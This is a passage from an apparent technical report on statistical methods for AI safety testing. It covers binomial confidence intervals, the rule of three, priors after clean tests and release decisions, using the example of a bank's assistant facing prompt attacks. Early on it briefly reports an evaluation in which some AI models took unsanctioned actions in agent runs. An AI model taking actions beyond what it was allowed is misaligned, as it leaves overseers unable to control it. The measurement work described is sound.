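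Thulin notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals, and Agresti and Min give legal and regulatory work as the main case in which the guarantee matters. A developer that expects an outside body to check its safety claims has good reason to report the exact interval, if only because nobody can then accuse it of choosing a formula to make the system look safer. For internal comparisons between versions, the Wilson interval is good enough.

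### Shorter exact intervals, and a compromise

Clopper and Pearson limit each of the two errors to 2.5%. If we require only that they total at most 5%, we can divide them unevenly and get a shorter interval with the same overall guarantee. Theodore Sterne did this in 1954. For each candidate p, he collected the most probable counts until their total probability reached 95%, and he rejected that p if the observed count was not among them.

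Sterne's method can produce a set with a gap. Schilling and Doi, in *A Coverage Probability Approach to Finding an Optimal Binomial Confidence Procedure*, give an example with 20 trials, no successes and a 90% level. The set runs from 0 to 12.7% and from 14.1% to 14.7%. A tester would have to report that a failure rate of 14.5% is compatible with the data but 13% is not.

Later methods repair this fault but introduce others. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval is the shortest exact interval and has no holes, but it is not nested, so the 90% interval can extend beyond the 95% interval for the same data. Helge Blaker's interval, published in 2000, is nested and always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, but it can have holes, and its upper limit may stay the same when the confidence level changes. According to Agresti and Min, no method can combine the shortest length, nesting and freedom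 from holes. Thulin would keep Clopper–Pearson because it is nested, has no holes and has limits that always change with the confidence level.

The mid-P interval is a compromise between exact and approximate methods. It uses the Clopper–Pearson equations but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For the upper limit, we solve:

P(X < x | p) + ½P(X = x | p) = α/2

This shortens the interval, but coverage is no longer guaranteed to reach the nominal level at every p. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly show in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the mid-P interval still has a weaker guarantee. As p increases, the coverage of a one-sided limit follows a sawtooth, moving steadily one way and then jumping back. For all commonly used confidence levels, the coverage of a mid-P limit averaged over any single tooth is at least the nominal level. The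 Wilson interval does not have this property.

The table applies these methods to the AISI results.

| 95% interval | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Coverage at least 95% for every p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.7% to 65.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% | Yes |
| Blyth–Still | 8.7% to 61.9% | 26.7% to 85.0% | Yes |
| Blaker | 8.7% to 61.9% | 28.3% to 85.0% | Yes |
| Mid-P | 8.3% to 62.0% | 29.1% to 85.8% | No |
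| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 31.3% to 83.2% | No |

Agresti and Min found that, for ten trials, the Blyth–Still interval is on average 6.5% shorter than the Clopper–Pearson interval. Even so, no method in the table gives a precise estimate from ten runs.

### Upper bounds for safety claims

A release decision usually needs only the one-sided upper bound, and the exact version puts the whole 5% error on one side:

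P(X ≤ x | p_U) = 0.05

Its solution is the 95% quantile of Beta(x+1, n−x), which gives the bank's bound of 3.1%. The upper limit of the two-sided interval, 3.57%, is a 97.5% upper bound. The one-sided bound would support a claim that the rate is below 3.5%, but the two-sided interval would not, so a bank must choose between them before the test.

The charge of wastefulness is weaker for a one-sided bound. We can shorten a two-sided interval and keep its guarantee by dividing the error unevenly, but a one-sided bound has only one error to control. No valid upper bound that rises with the count can be lower than the exact one. Suppose a method gave an upper bound of 2.9% for the bank's 2 successes, and the true rate were 3%. Every test with two or fewer successes would then give a bound below the true rate. This would happen 5.9% of the time, more often than the permitted 5%. The same reasoning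 works for any count and any bound below the exact one. Wang (2010), in *On Construction of the Smallest One-Sided Confidence Interval*, credits L. N. Bol'shev with deriving the smallest valid one-sided interval for a single proportion in 1965. Wang derived it independently in 2006.

The only way to lower the bound is therefore to give up the guarantee. Thulin calculates that the exact bound is on average 1/(2n) further from p than the best approximate bounds. For 200 trials, this difference is a quarter of a percentage point.

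### Why a good two-sided method can give a poor bound

The upper end of a well-regarded two-sided interval may not be a reliable upper bound when used alone. A two-sided interval can have coverage close to 95% even though it misses too often at one end, because it misses too rarely at the other.

Suppose the bank's true rate is 3% and it runs 200 trials. An evenly balanced 95% interval would have a lower limit that is too high 2.5% of the time and an upper limit that is too low 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to the target at 94.4%, but its lower limit is too high 4.0% of the time and its upper limit is too low only 1.6% of the time. The Wald interval has coverage of 93.3%. Its lower limit is too high only 0.8% of the time, but its upper limit is too low, and so understates the risk, 5.9% of the time, more than twice the balanced rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval's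 lower limit is too high 1.8% of the time, and its upper limit is too low 1.6% of the time.

The cause is the skewness of the binomial distribution at low rates, which a symmetric normal curve does not capture, so each limit has an error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The two errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel in a two-sided interval, but a one-sided bound contains just one of them. Brown and colleagues confirm that the Wald and Wilson intervals have this defect and that the Jeffreys interval does not. They declined to say whether every two-sided interval should have accurate ends, but thought it probably should if people will use the ends separately, as safety testers will.

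Peter Hall in 1982 and Tony Cai in 2005 worked out corrections using an Edgeworth expansion, which adds terms for skewness to the normal approximation. Hall's correction moves the one-sided Wald bound towards one half by:

(z²/3 + 1/6)(1 − 2p̂)/n

For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645, and the bank's bound rises by 0.52 percentage points. Cai's bound keeps more terms of the expansion. Yan Liu and Phillip Kott later modified Hall's formula to work better when the observed rate is near 0 or 1. The table gives each method's upper bound for the bank's data.

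| Method | 95% upper bound for 2 successes in 200 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 2.16% |
| Hall | 2.68% |
| Jeffreys | 2.74% |
| Cai | 2.76% |
| Kott–Liu | 2.80% |
| Mid-P | 2.82% |
| Wilson | 2.98% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.11% |

The skewness-corrected, Jeffreys and mid-P bounds are within 0.14 points of one another. The Wald bound is far below them, and the Wilson bound is somewhat above them.

In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott compared ten methods for samples of 30 by calculating coverage at 999 values of p. They plotted lower bounds, but a lower bound on the rate of successful attacks equals 1 minus the upper bound on the rate of failed ones, so their results for lower bounds near p = 1 also apply to upper bounds near p = 0.

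Read this way, the exact upper bound always had at least 95% coverage, and it had 100% coverage for true rates up to 9.5%. At those rates, a test of 30 trials has at least a 5% chance of producing no successes, so even a count of zero can't rule the rate out. The Wilson bound was also too cautious at low rates, though less so. The Wald bound was not cautious enough, and the Jeffreys and Hall bounds had sharp drops in coverage at true rates near 0.

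Liu and Kott preferred the Cai and Kott–Liu bounds, whose coverage was close to 95% almost everywhere. They report that coverage was lowest at a true rate of around 7%, where it fell to 88% for Cai's bound and 90.1% for their own. Below that rate, coverage rose to 100%. Mid-P also did reasonably well at low rates, and was more conservative than either bound when the true rate was below 5%.

Two details affect how far we can rely on the comparison. When no attack has succeeded, the Wald formula breaks down and Liu and Kott substitute the exact bound, which hides the Wald bound's worst failure. They also calculate mid-P limits by averaging two Beta quantiles, a shortcut that Brown and colleagues also use, but Thulin points out that it depends on a false identity. For the bank, the shortcut gives 2.73% instead of the correct 2.82%, so a true mid-P bound is somewhat more cautious than the one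 Liu and Kott tested.

For a release decision, the exact bound seems the best default. No other valid bound is lower, it takes one line of code to calculate, and when it errs, it overstates the risk. If the bank used mid-P instead, its bound on expected failures from 10,000 attacks would drop from 311 to 282, a reduction too small to justify a dispute with a regulator.

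## What can be concluded when no attack has succeeded?

Suppose the bank fixes the fault behind its two disclosures and tests the new version with 200 fresh attack prompts, all of which fail. The observed attack success rate is now 0%, but the true rate may be higher. The exact upper bound still applies, and its formula is simple enough here to work out by hand.

### The rule of three

Each attack fails with probability 1−p, so n independent attacks all fail with probability (1−p)^n. The exact upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to the permitted error α:

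(1 − p_U)^n = α

p_U = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 200 trials and α = 0.05, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.49%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n ln(1−p_U) = ln α. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the 95% bound is approximately:

p_U ≈ 3/n

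This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice for surgeons in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), because some surgeons were claiming zero mortality in their own series of operations, and recommended the rule for more than 30 patients. The rule gives a bound of 10% at 30 trials, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 30% at 10 trials, where the exact bound is 25.9%. The approximation is always slightly too high, so it errs on the safe side. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

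The rule shows that a short clean record proves little. In AISI's evaluation, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs combined. Even if those runs had been independent trials, the upper bound on the five models' average rate would be 6.6%. That is higher than the 3% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol, so we cannot conclude that the five behaved better.

Testers should not add or average bounds from separate tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their overstatement of risk. Suppose the bank divides its attacks into ten equally common categories and runs 200 clean trials in each. Each category has a bound of 1.49%, so the average is also 1.49%. Pooling all 2,000 clean trials instead gives a bound of 0.15% on the overall rate.

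### How many clean trials a claim needs

To plan a test, we choose the highest acceptable rate p₀ and solve the same equation for n:

n = ln α / ln(1−p₀)

We then round up to a whole number.

| Claim: p is at most | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
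| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

If no attack succeeds, lowering the upper bound on the attack success rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

These are minimum numbers of trials, enough only if no attack succeeds. One successful attack in 2,995 trials raises the bound to 0.16%, and a tester who plans to allow for one needs about 4,740 trials to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a successful attack.

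### Why the prior matters most here

Different methods can give very different bounds when no attack has succeeded. The table shows one-sided 95% upper bounds for 100 clean trials.

| Method | Upper bound for 0 in 100 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1.90% |
| Wilson | 2.63% |
| Uniform prior, Beta(1,1) | 2.92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.95% |

Although the uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance, the uniform prior gives almost the same bound as the exact method, while the Jeffreys prior gives a bound a third lower.

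With a Beta(a, b) prior and x successful attacks in n trials, the posterior for the success rate p is Beta(a+x, b+n−x). Whether a is 1 or 1/2 hardly matters after 50 successes, but it matters after none, because the first parameter is then just a. The posterior density near zero is in that case roughly proportional to p^(a−1) e^(−np), so if we measure p in units of 1/n, its shape depends only on a. The 95% upper bound is about 3.0/n when a is 1 and 1.9/n when a is 1/2. More trials without a success reduce both bounds by the same factor, so the first stays about 1.6 times the second.

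Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, varied a between 0 and 1 in a symmetric Beta(a,a) prior. For 10 clean trials, the upper bound ranged from 23.8% down to values arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that such priors are not really noninformative here and that an analysis based on one cannot claim to be objective.

According to *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011), *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) used examples to show that the information in priors with a below 1 affects the posterior too much. The density of these priors rises to infinity at zero, and a test with no successful attacks removes the matching peak at one, so the posterior concentrates near zero. In Kerman's extreme case, a is so close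 to zero that a single failed attack makes an analyst almost certain that p is negligible.

Kerman replies that the uniform prior can also be too informative, because it pulls estimates upwards. After one success in 40 trials, it gives a 73% probability that p is above the observed rate, compared with 57% for the Jeffreys prior. He proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which splits the probability almost equally above and below the observed rate. The split is this even only if at least one attack succeeds and at least one fails, so his argument does not help to choose a prior for a clean test. For a clean test, his prior would give a bound of about 1.5/n, which is even lower than the Jeffreys bound.

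For a safety claim, the uniform prior is the better default of these. If the true rate were 2%, 100 trials would produce no successes 13% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound of 1.90% would then be too low. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, also favour the uniform prior. They found that it is one of only two common noninformative priors that agree with the rule of three, and that the exact bound is the only popular non-Bayesian method that does.

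### Informative priors

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what the analyst knows instead of using a default. A uniform prior assigns a 50% probability to failure rates above one half, which is absurd for a system anyone would consider releasing. In their example, an old medical imaging dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new dye had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old dye.

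They suppose that an expert expects the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, with a mean risk of 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these two judgements is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 clean cases, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value.

Most of that reduction comes from the prior. The distribution fitted to the expert's two modest-sounding judgements also implies a probability of about two thirds that the risk is below one in a million, before any patient has received the dye. The expert never stated this belief, which results from the choice of a beta distribution.

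An informative prior can also raise the bound. With the bank's earlier prior of Beta(5,95), based on an older version of the assistant, 200 trials without a successful attack give a posterior of Beta(5,295). The upper bound is 3.0%, twice the exact bound.

Winkler and colleagues also object to treating an upper bound as cautious in every calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder is about 2% if we use the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, and about 5% if we use the posterior mean from a prior based on medical advice. Overstating the false-positive rate made the result look less alarming. A bank would make the same mistake if it used an upper bound for its fraud monitor's false-alarm rate and dismissed the first alarm as a result.

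### From one trial to a million

So far the claims have concerned the probability of failure in one trial. A bank that is about to release its assistant will also want to know how likely it is to get through a whole year of attacks. For a known p, the next m attacks all fail with probability (1−p)^m. Since p is unknown, we average this over the posterior. With a uniform prior and n clean trials, the posterior density is (n+1)(1−p)^n, and the average is:

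∫ (1−p)^m (n+1)(1−p)^n dp = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

For m = 1, this probability is given by Laplace's rule of succession, (n+1)/(n+2). For m = n it is about one half, so after a clean test there is only about an even chance that the same number of further attacks will all fail. The bank's pilot version faces 10,000 attacks a year, and after 200 clean trials its chance of a year without disclosures is 201/10,201, or about 2%.

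The rule of three gives 3 as the upper limit on the *expected* number of failures in a second run of n trials. People sometimes misread this as a limit on the actual number, which, as Tuyl and colleagues point out, also varies by chance. With a uniform prior and a large n, the probability of more than k failures in the second run is about (1/2)^(k+1). The probability of three or fewer is therefore about 93.75%, just short of 95%, so they suggest a "Rule of Four" instead.

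The forecast is much worse when deployment is far longer than the test. After 3,000 clean trials, the rule of three supports the claim that p is at most 1 in 1,000. But the probability that the next million attacks all fail is only 3,001/1,003,001, or 0.3%.

This figure depends almost entirely on the prior. A million attacks are likely to be clean only if p is around one in a million or less, and the uniform prior gives rates that low a probability of one in a million. The test result does little to correct this because it barely distinguishes a rate of one in a million from one in 100,000. The test would be clean 99.7% of the time at the first rate and 97% of the time at the second, even though we would expect ten failures in a million attacks at the second.

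The Jeffreys prior, with more weight near zero, raises the probability of a clean million to 5.5%. A prior that allows p to be exactly zero has a far greater effect. Harold Jeffreys, the British statistician behind that prior, disliked the fact that under a uniform prior no amount of favourable evidence could make a general law probable. In reply, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts, he set aside a share k of the prior probability for each of the two extremes, "never" and "always". If the rest is uniform, the probability that p is exactly zero after n clean trials is:

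(n+1)k / ((n+1)k + 1 − 2k)

With k = 1/4, the posterior probability that the success rate is exactly zero is (n+1)/(n+3), or 99.9% after 3,000 trials with no success. If we put only 1% of the prior probability on zero and spread the other 99% uniformly, the posterior probability is still 97%.

| Prior | Probability that the next million attacks all fail, after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.3% |
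| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 5.5% |
| 1% on p = 0, the rest uniform | 97% |
| A quarter on each extreme, the rest uniform | 99.9% |

Every row uses the same data. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) calls Jeffreys's construction ingenious but ad hoc. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes another way to place the point mass.

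Whether p can be zero depends on the system. Conventional software may contain no faults, in which case no input will make it fail. A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write that the probability of a harmful reply is therefore "rarely exactly zero". In one of their examples, a model gave no harmful replies to a prompt at a less random sampling setting and four at a more random one. A tester who had used only the first setting could have mistaken a low rate for a rate of zero. A prior with a lump of probability at zero is therefore hard to justify for a language model, unless something outside the model makes the failure impossible. For example, the bank's assistant cannot disclose account details it has no way to retrieve.

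### The limit on testing for very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Requirements for life-critical systems such as aircraft controls have traditionally set the probability of failure at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to check such a figure by testing.

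If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating the failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure.

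Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required rate, which it reached after 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the generous assumption that the straight line continues far beyond the data.

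Driverless cars pose a similar problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers in the United States. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the developer changed the software during that time, the earlier miles would be evidence about a different system.

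*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who in 1993 also argued that testing cannot confirm ultra-high reliability. It adds that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The argument is weaker for systems that can be tested much faster than they operate in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 days of testing. They did not think this would help with real-time control systems, but it applies to many tests of language models. A large developer could send three million short prompts and, if none succeeded, support a claim that the success rate is below one in a million per attack. It could not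 do the same with agent runs that last for hours. Butler and Finelli also note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is also true when someone has to read the transcripts.

Even three million trials without a successful attack would not guarantee that every attack fails in deployment. If the system then faced 100 million attacks, a success rate of one in a million would mean 100 expected successes.

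### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main reply to this argument is that tests are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may have analysed parts of the code for correctness, or seen the same software work well elsewhere. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence in the prior, but a fully specified prior may contain beliefs that nobody holds, as in the case of the imaging dye. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring the assessor to state only a few beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The reported result is the one for the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

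Suppose the bank wants to claim that p is at most b, and can justify a probability θ that p is at most some smaller value ε. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the confidence in such a claim as the posterior probability that p is at most b. To make this as low as possible, we put all the probability θ at ε, where a clean test is least likely among the good rates. We put the rest just above b, where a clean test is most likely among the bad ones. After n clean trials, the confidence is then at least:

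θ(1−ε)^n / (θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−b)^n)

If b = 1 in 1,000, ε = 1 in 10,000 and θ = 50%, the bank can be at least 94% confident in its claim after 3,000 clean trials. It would reach 95% after 3,270 trials, not many more than the 2,995 that the exact bound requires. For a claim of this size, then, most of the support comes from the test, and the bank only has to defend an even chance that its system is ten times better than required.

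Predictions about long deployments depend much more on the stated belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest possible probability, given that belief, that the next m uses will be free of failures. After a test with no failures, the least favourable prior places all the probability that the assessor has not assigned to low failure rates on a single rate, which is high enough to make a failure in service likely but low enough that the test could have found none.

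This changes the earlier result for a prior with 1% on p = 0. When the other 99% was spread uniformly, 3,000 trials without a successful attack ruled out nearly all the alternatives, so the probability that the next million attacks would all fail was 97%. The least favourable prior instead puts the 99% at a success rate of about one in 100,000, which 3,000 trials can hardly rule out, and the probability drops to 1%.

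Suppose the bank can justify a much stronger belief, a 90% probability that p is below one in ten million. The table gives the lowest probability of a clean million consistent with this belief.

| Clean trials | Lowest probability that the next million attacks all fail |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| 3,000 | 81.6% |
| 1 million | 88.1% |
| 10 million | 90.1% |

The first 3,000 trials add almost nothing, because the bank had nearly all of its assurance before the test began. No number of clean trials could raise the lowest probability above 90.5%, which is the chance of no failures in a million when p is exactly one in ten million. If the bank could claim only 90% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the lowest probability would be practically zero however long it tested. A rate just below 1 in 1,000 would fit that belief and still produce about a thousand failures in a million.

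Conservative Bayesian inference therefore does not remove the limit that Butler and Finelli described. The assessor still needs a justified belief about rates as low as the claim requires, and the evidence for it must come from outside the test, or the same trials would count twice. Salako and Muhammad list successful operation in other environments, analysis of the code and the quality of the development process as sources of such evidence. Code analysis is largely unavailable for a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of instructions that an engineer can check. A bank can better justify a strong belief about ordinary software around the model, such as an access control that blocks requests for other customers' accounts.

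Salako and Muhammad add that the method is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular model of the trials. The least favourable prior for a bound on p is not the least favourable for a prediction, so the assessor has to recalculate it for each claim. The formulas also assume independent trials with a constant p, and Salako and Xingyu Zhao had earlier found that even small departures from this assumption can change the results substantially.

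## How should the cost of errors decide how much to test and whether to release?

After 200 clean trials, the bank has an upper bound of 1.49%, but whether to release its assistant also depends on what a release is worth, what a disclosure costs, and what more testing would cost. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed the general theory of such choices in the 1940s. He treated a statistical procedure as a rule for choosing an action and judged the rule by the losses its mistakes cause.

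### Loss and risk

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, begins with a factory lot in which an unknown proportion p of the items are defective. An inspector examines a sample and then takes one of two actions, accepting the lot or rejecting it. Accepting is better if p is below some value p₀, and rejecting is better if p is above it. A loss is a number for how bad an action is at a given p. The better action has a loss of zero, and in Wald's example the loss from the worse one grows with the distance between p and p₀:

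loss from accepting = c₁(p − p₀) if p is above p₀

loss from rejecting = c₂(p₀ − p) if p is below p₀

The bank's pilot version faces 10,000 attacks a year, and each disclosure costs £100, so a year of use causes an expected £1,000,000 × p of harm. Suppose releasing it earns £10,000 a year before subtracting this harm. Release is then profitable if p is below the break-even rate p₀ of 1%. Releasing the assistant loses £10,000 a year if p is 2%, while withholding it forgoes £5,000 a year if p is 0.5%.

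The bank doesn't know p, so it needs a rule for choosing an action based on the test result. Wald defines the risk of a rule at a given p as the expected loss over all the results the test might produce, plus the expected cost of the test. The table compares two rules for a test of 200 attacks and leaves out the cost of testing, which is the same for both.

| True p | Expected loss if the bank releases only after 0 successes | Expected loss if it releases after 0 or 1 |
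|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £1,632 | £157 |
| 0.5% | £3,165 | £1,321 |
| 1% | £0 | £0 |
| 2% | £176 | £894 |

The stricter rule costs more than the more lenient one when the assistant is safe enough to release, and less when it isn't. No rule has the lowest risk at every p, so the bank needs another principle to choose one.

### Admissible, Bayes and minimax rules

The bank can discard some rules without knowing p. If it ran 200 trials but estimated p from only the first 100, its average squared error would be twice as large as if it had used all 200, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Wald calls a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well at every p and better at some p.

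Admissibility alone rules out very little. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) describes an estimator that gives 80% of the weight to a number chosen before the test and 20% to the data. It is admissible whichever number the analyst chooses, because it does very well if p is close to that number.

Wald considers two ways to narrow the choice. A Bayes rule minimises the expected loss averaged over a prior for p. A minimax rule needs no prior and minimises the largest expected loss at any p. Suppose the bank runs 200 trials and releases the assistant if the number of successes is no higher than a set limit. The minimax limit is one success, which keeps the expected loss to at most about £1,360 for any p. The maximum expected loss is about £3,310 if the limit is zero, and more than £2,350 if it is two.

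Robbins (1951), in *Statistical decision functions*, a review of Wald's book, described these approaches as extremes of optimism and pessimism. He expected most statisticians to fall between them, with only vague feelings about which values of p are likely. He also remarked that nature, unlike an opponent in a game, can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose. An attacker does want that, but the attacker's choice of attack is a separate problem, covered in a later section.

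### The best estimate depends on the loss

Minimax reasoning gives a sensible release rule here, but it can give a very poor estimate of a small failure rate. Suppose that the tester has to report a single number for p and that the loss is the squared error. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann found explicit minimax estimates for several problems of this kind in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (1950). For a proportion, the estimate is:

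(x + √n/2)/(n + √n)

Hoff derives it by looking for a Bayes estimator whose risk is the same at every p. With a Beta(a,b) prior, the estimate that minimises expected squared error is the posterior mean, (a+x)/(a+b+n). Its mean squared error is the sum of its variance and its squared bias:

[np(1−p) + (a − (a+b)p)²] / (a+b+n)²

For the risk to stay constant as p changes, the terms in p and p² must both vanish. That requires (a+b)² = n and 2a(a+b) = n, so a and b are both √n/2. The constant risk is then 1/(2(1+√n))². No estimator can have a lower maximum risk, because under this prior every other estimator has an average risk at least as high, and its maximum can't be below its average.

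After 0 successes in 100 trials, the minimax estimate is 5/110, or 4.5%. Its root mean squared error is also 4.5 percentage points, whatever p is. The two figures match because every attack fails when p = 0, so the error equals the estimate. At p = 1%, the ordinary estimate x/n has a root mean squared error of only 1 point. The minimax estimate has a smaller error only if p is between 29% and 71%, and even at p = 50% the difference is small, with 4.5 points for the minimax estimate and 5 for x/n.

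With 100 trials, the prior behind the estimate is Beta(5,5), which assigns a probability of about one in 80 million to a failure rate below 1%. Squared errors tend to be largest when p is near one half, so a rule that guards against the worst case improves accuracy for systems that fail about half the time. It does so by giving up accuracy at low failure rates, where the developer of a well-defended system needs it.

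Robbins used this example to argue that minimax solutions would interest few statisticians. He wrote that in large samples the ordinary estimate has a far smaller risk everywhere except in a small interval around one half. That is an exaggeration, since the ratio of the ordinary estimate's mean squared error to the minimax estimate's approaches 4p(1−p), which is 64% at p = 20%. But at p = 1% the ratio is only about 4%, so his objection is sound for rare failures.

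A different loss gives a different minimax estimate. If we divide the squared error by p(1−p), an error of one percentage point counts for more when p is near 0 or 1. The ordinary estimate x/n then has a constant risk of 1/n, and Hoff notes that it is minimax. After 100 trials with no failures, the minimax estimate is 0% under this loss, compared with 4.5% under ordinary squared error.

If we instead measure the error relative to p, with a loss of (1 − estimate/p)², reporting 0 regardless of the data is minimax. Its loss is exactly 1 at every p. Any rule that reports a positive number after a clean test has a loss that grows without limit as p approaches 0, because almost every test is then clean and the report is many times too high. A rule that reports 0 after a clean test has a loss of 1 in almost every test at such rates, so its maximum can't be below 1 either. No finite test can measure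 an arbitrarily small p to within a given percentage, so minimizing the worst-case loss leads to reporting 0 even when p is large enough to measure.

When failures are rare, the choice of loss largely determines which systems a minimax estimate is designed for, so readers learn little from the word "minimax" unless they also know the loss.

### When underestimating is worse

All the losses so far penalize overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. In safety work, one is usually worse than the other. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Estimators under Asymmetric Loss* gives the example of a dam, where overestimating the peak flow wastes money on construction and underestimating it can flood a town.

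Suppose that each unit of underestimation costs K₁, each unit of overestimation costs K₂, and d is the reported value. Raising d slightly saves K₁ per unit if p is above d and costs K₂ per unit if p is below it. It is worth raising the report until the two balance:

K₁ × P(p > d) = K₂ × P(p < d)

The posterior gives the probabilities, which add up to 1, so the best value to report is the one that p exceeds with probability K₂/(K₁+K₂). Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* derives this result by calculus. If underestimating costs 19 times as much as overestimating, the probability is 1/20, so the best value to report is the 95th percentile of the posterior. If the two cost the same, it is the median.

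The table shows the best report for several losses after 0 successes in 200 trials, using a uniform prior.

| Loss | Best report | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Median | 0.34% |
| Squared error | Mean | 0.50% |
| Underestimating costs 19 times as much | 95th percentile | 1.48% |
| Underestimating costs 99 times as much | 99th percentile | 2.27% |

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) concludes that the forecast is the whole distribution, and that anyone who reduces it to one number should justify that number by the decision it will be used to make.

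One such decision is how much protection to buy in advance. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a user who pays a fixed price per unit of protection and suffers a larger loss for every unit of damage beyond it. The bank might set up capacity to deal with disclosures at £5 each, knowing that every disclosure beyond that capacity will cost £100 to handle in a hurry. Each unit too many wastes £5 and each unit too few costs an extra £95, which is a ratio of 19 to 1. For 10,000 attacks, the bank should prepare for about 148 disclosures, although it expects only about 50. (This ignores the chance variation in the count for a given p, which is small by comparison.)

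This gives an upper bound a meaning that doesn't depend on coverage. The exact bound after the same test is almost the same, at 1.49%, because of the link between exact and Bayesian limits that Thulin points out. But the 95% in the exact bound is its coverage, which needs no prior or loss, while the 95% in the decision comes from the ratio of two costs. If the ratio changed to 4 to 1, the best report would be the 80th percentile, and with a different prior, the bank's report could be far from the exact bound.

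The bank's gain from release is £10,000 − £1,000,000 × p. Because this is linear in p, the expected gain depends only on the posterior mean. With a mean of 0.50%, the expected gain is about £5,050, so the bank should release. The upper bound of 1.48% is above the break-even rate and would suggest withholding. But the break-even rate already includes the cost of disclosures, so using the upper bound would count that cost twice, unless the bank has some further reason for caution.

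### Release as acceptance sampling

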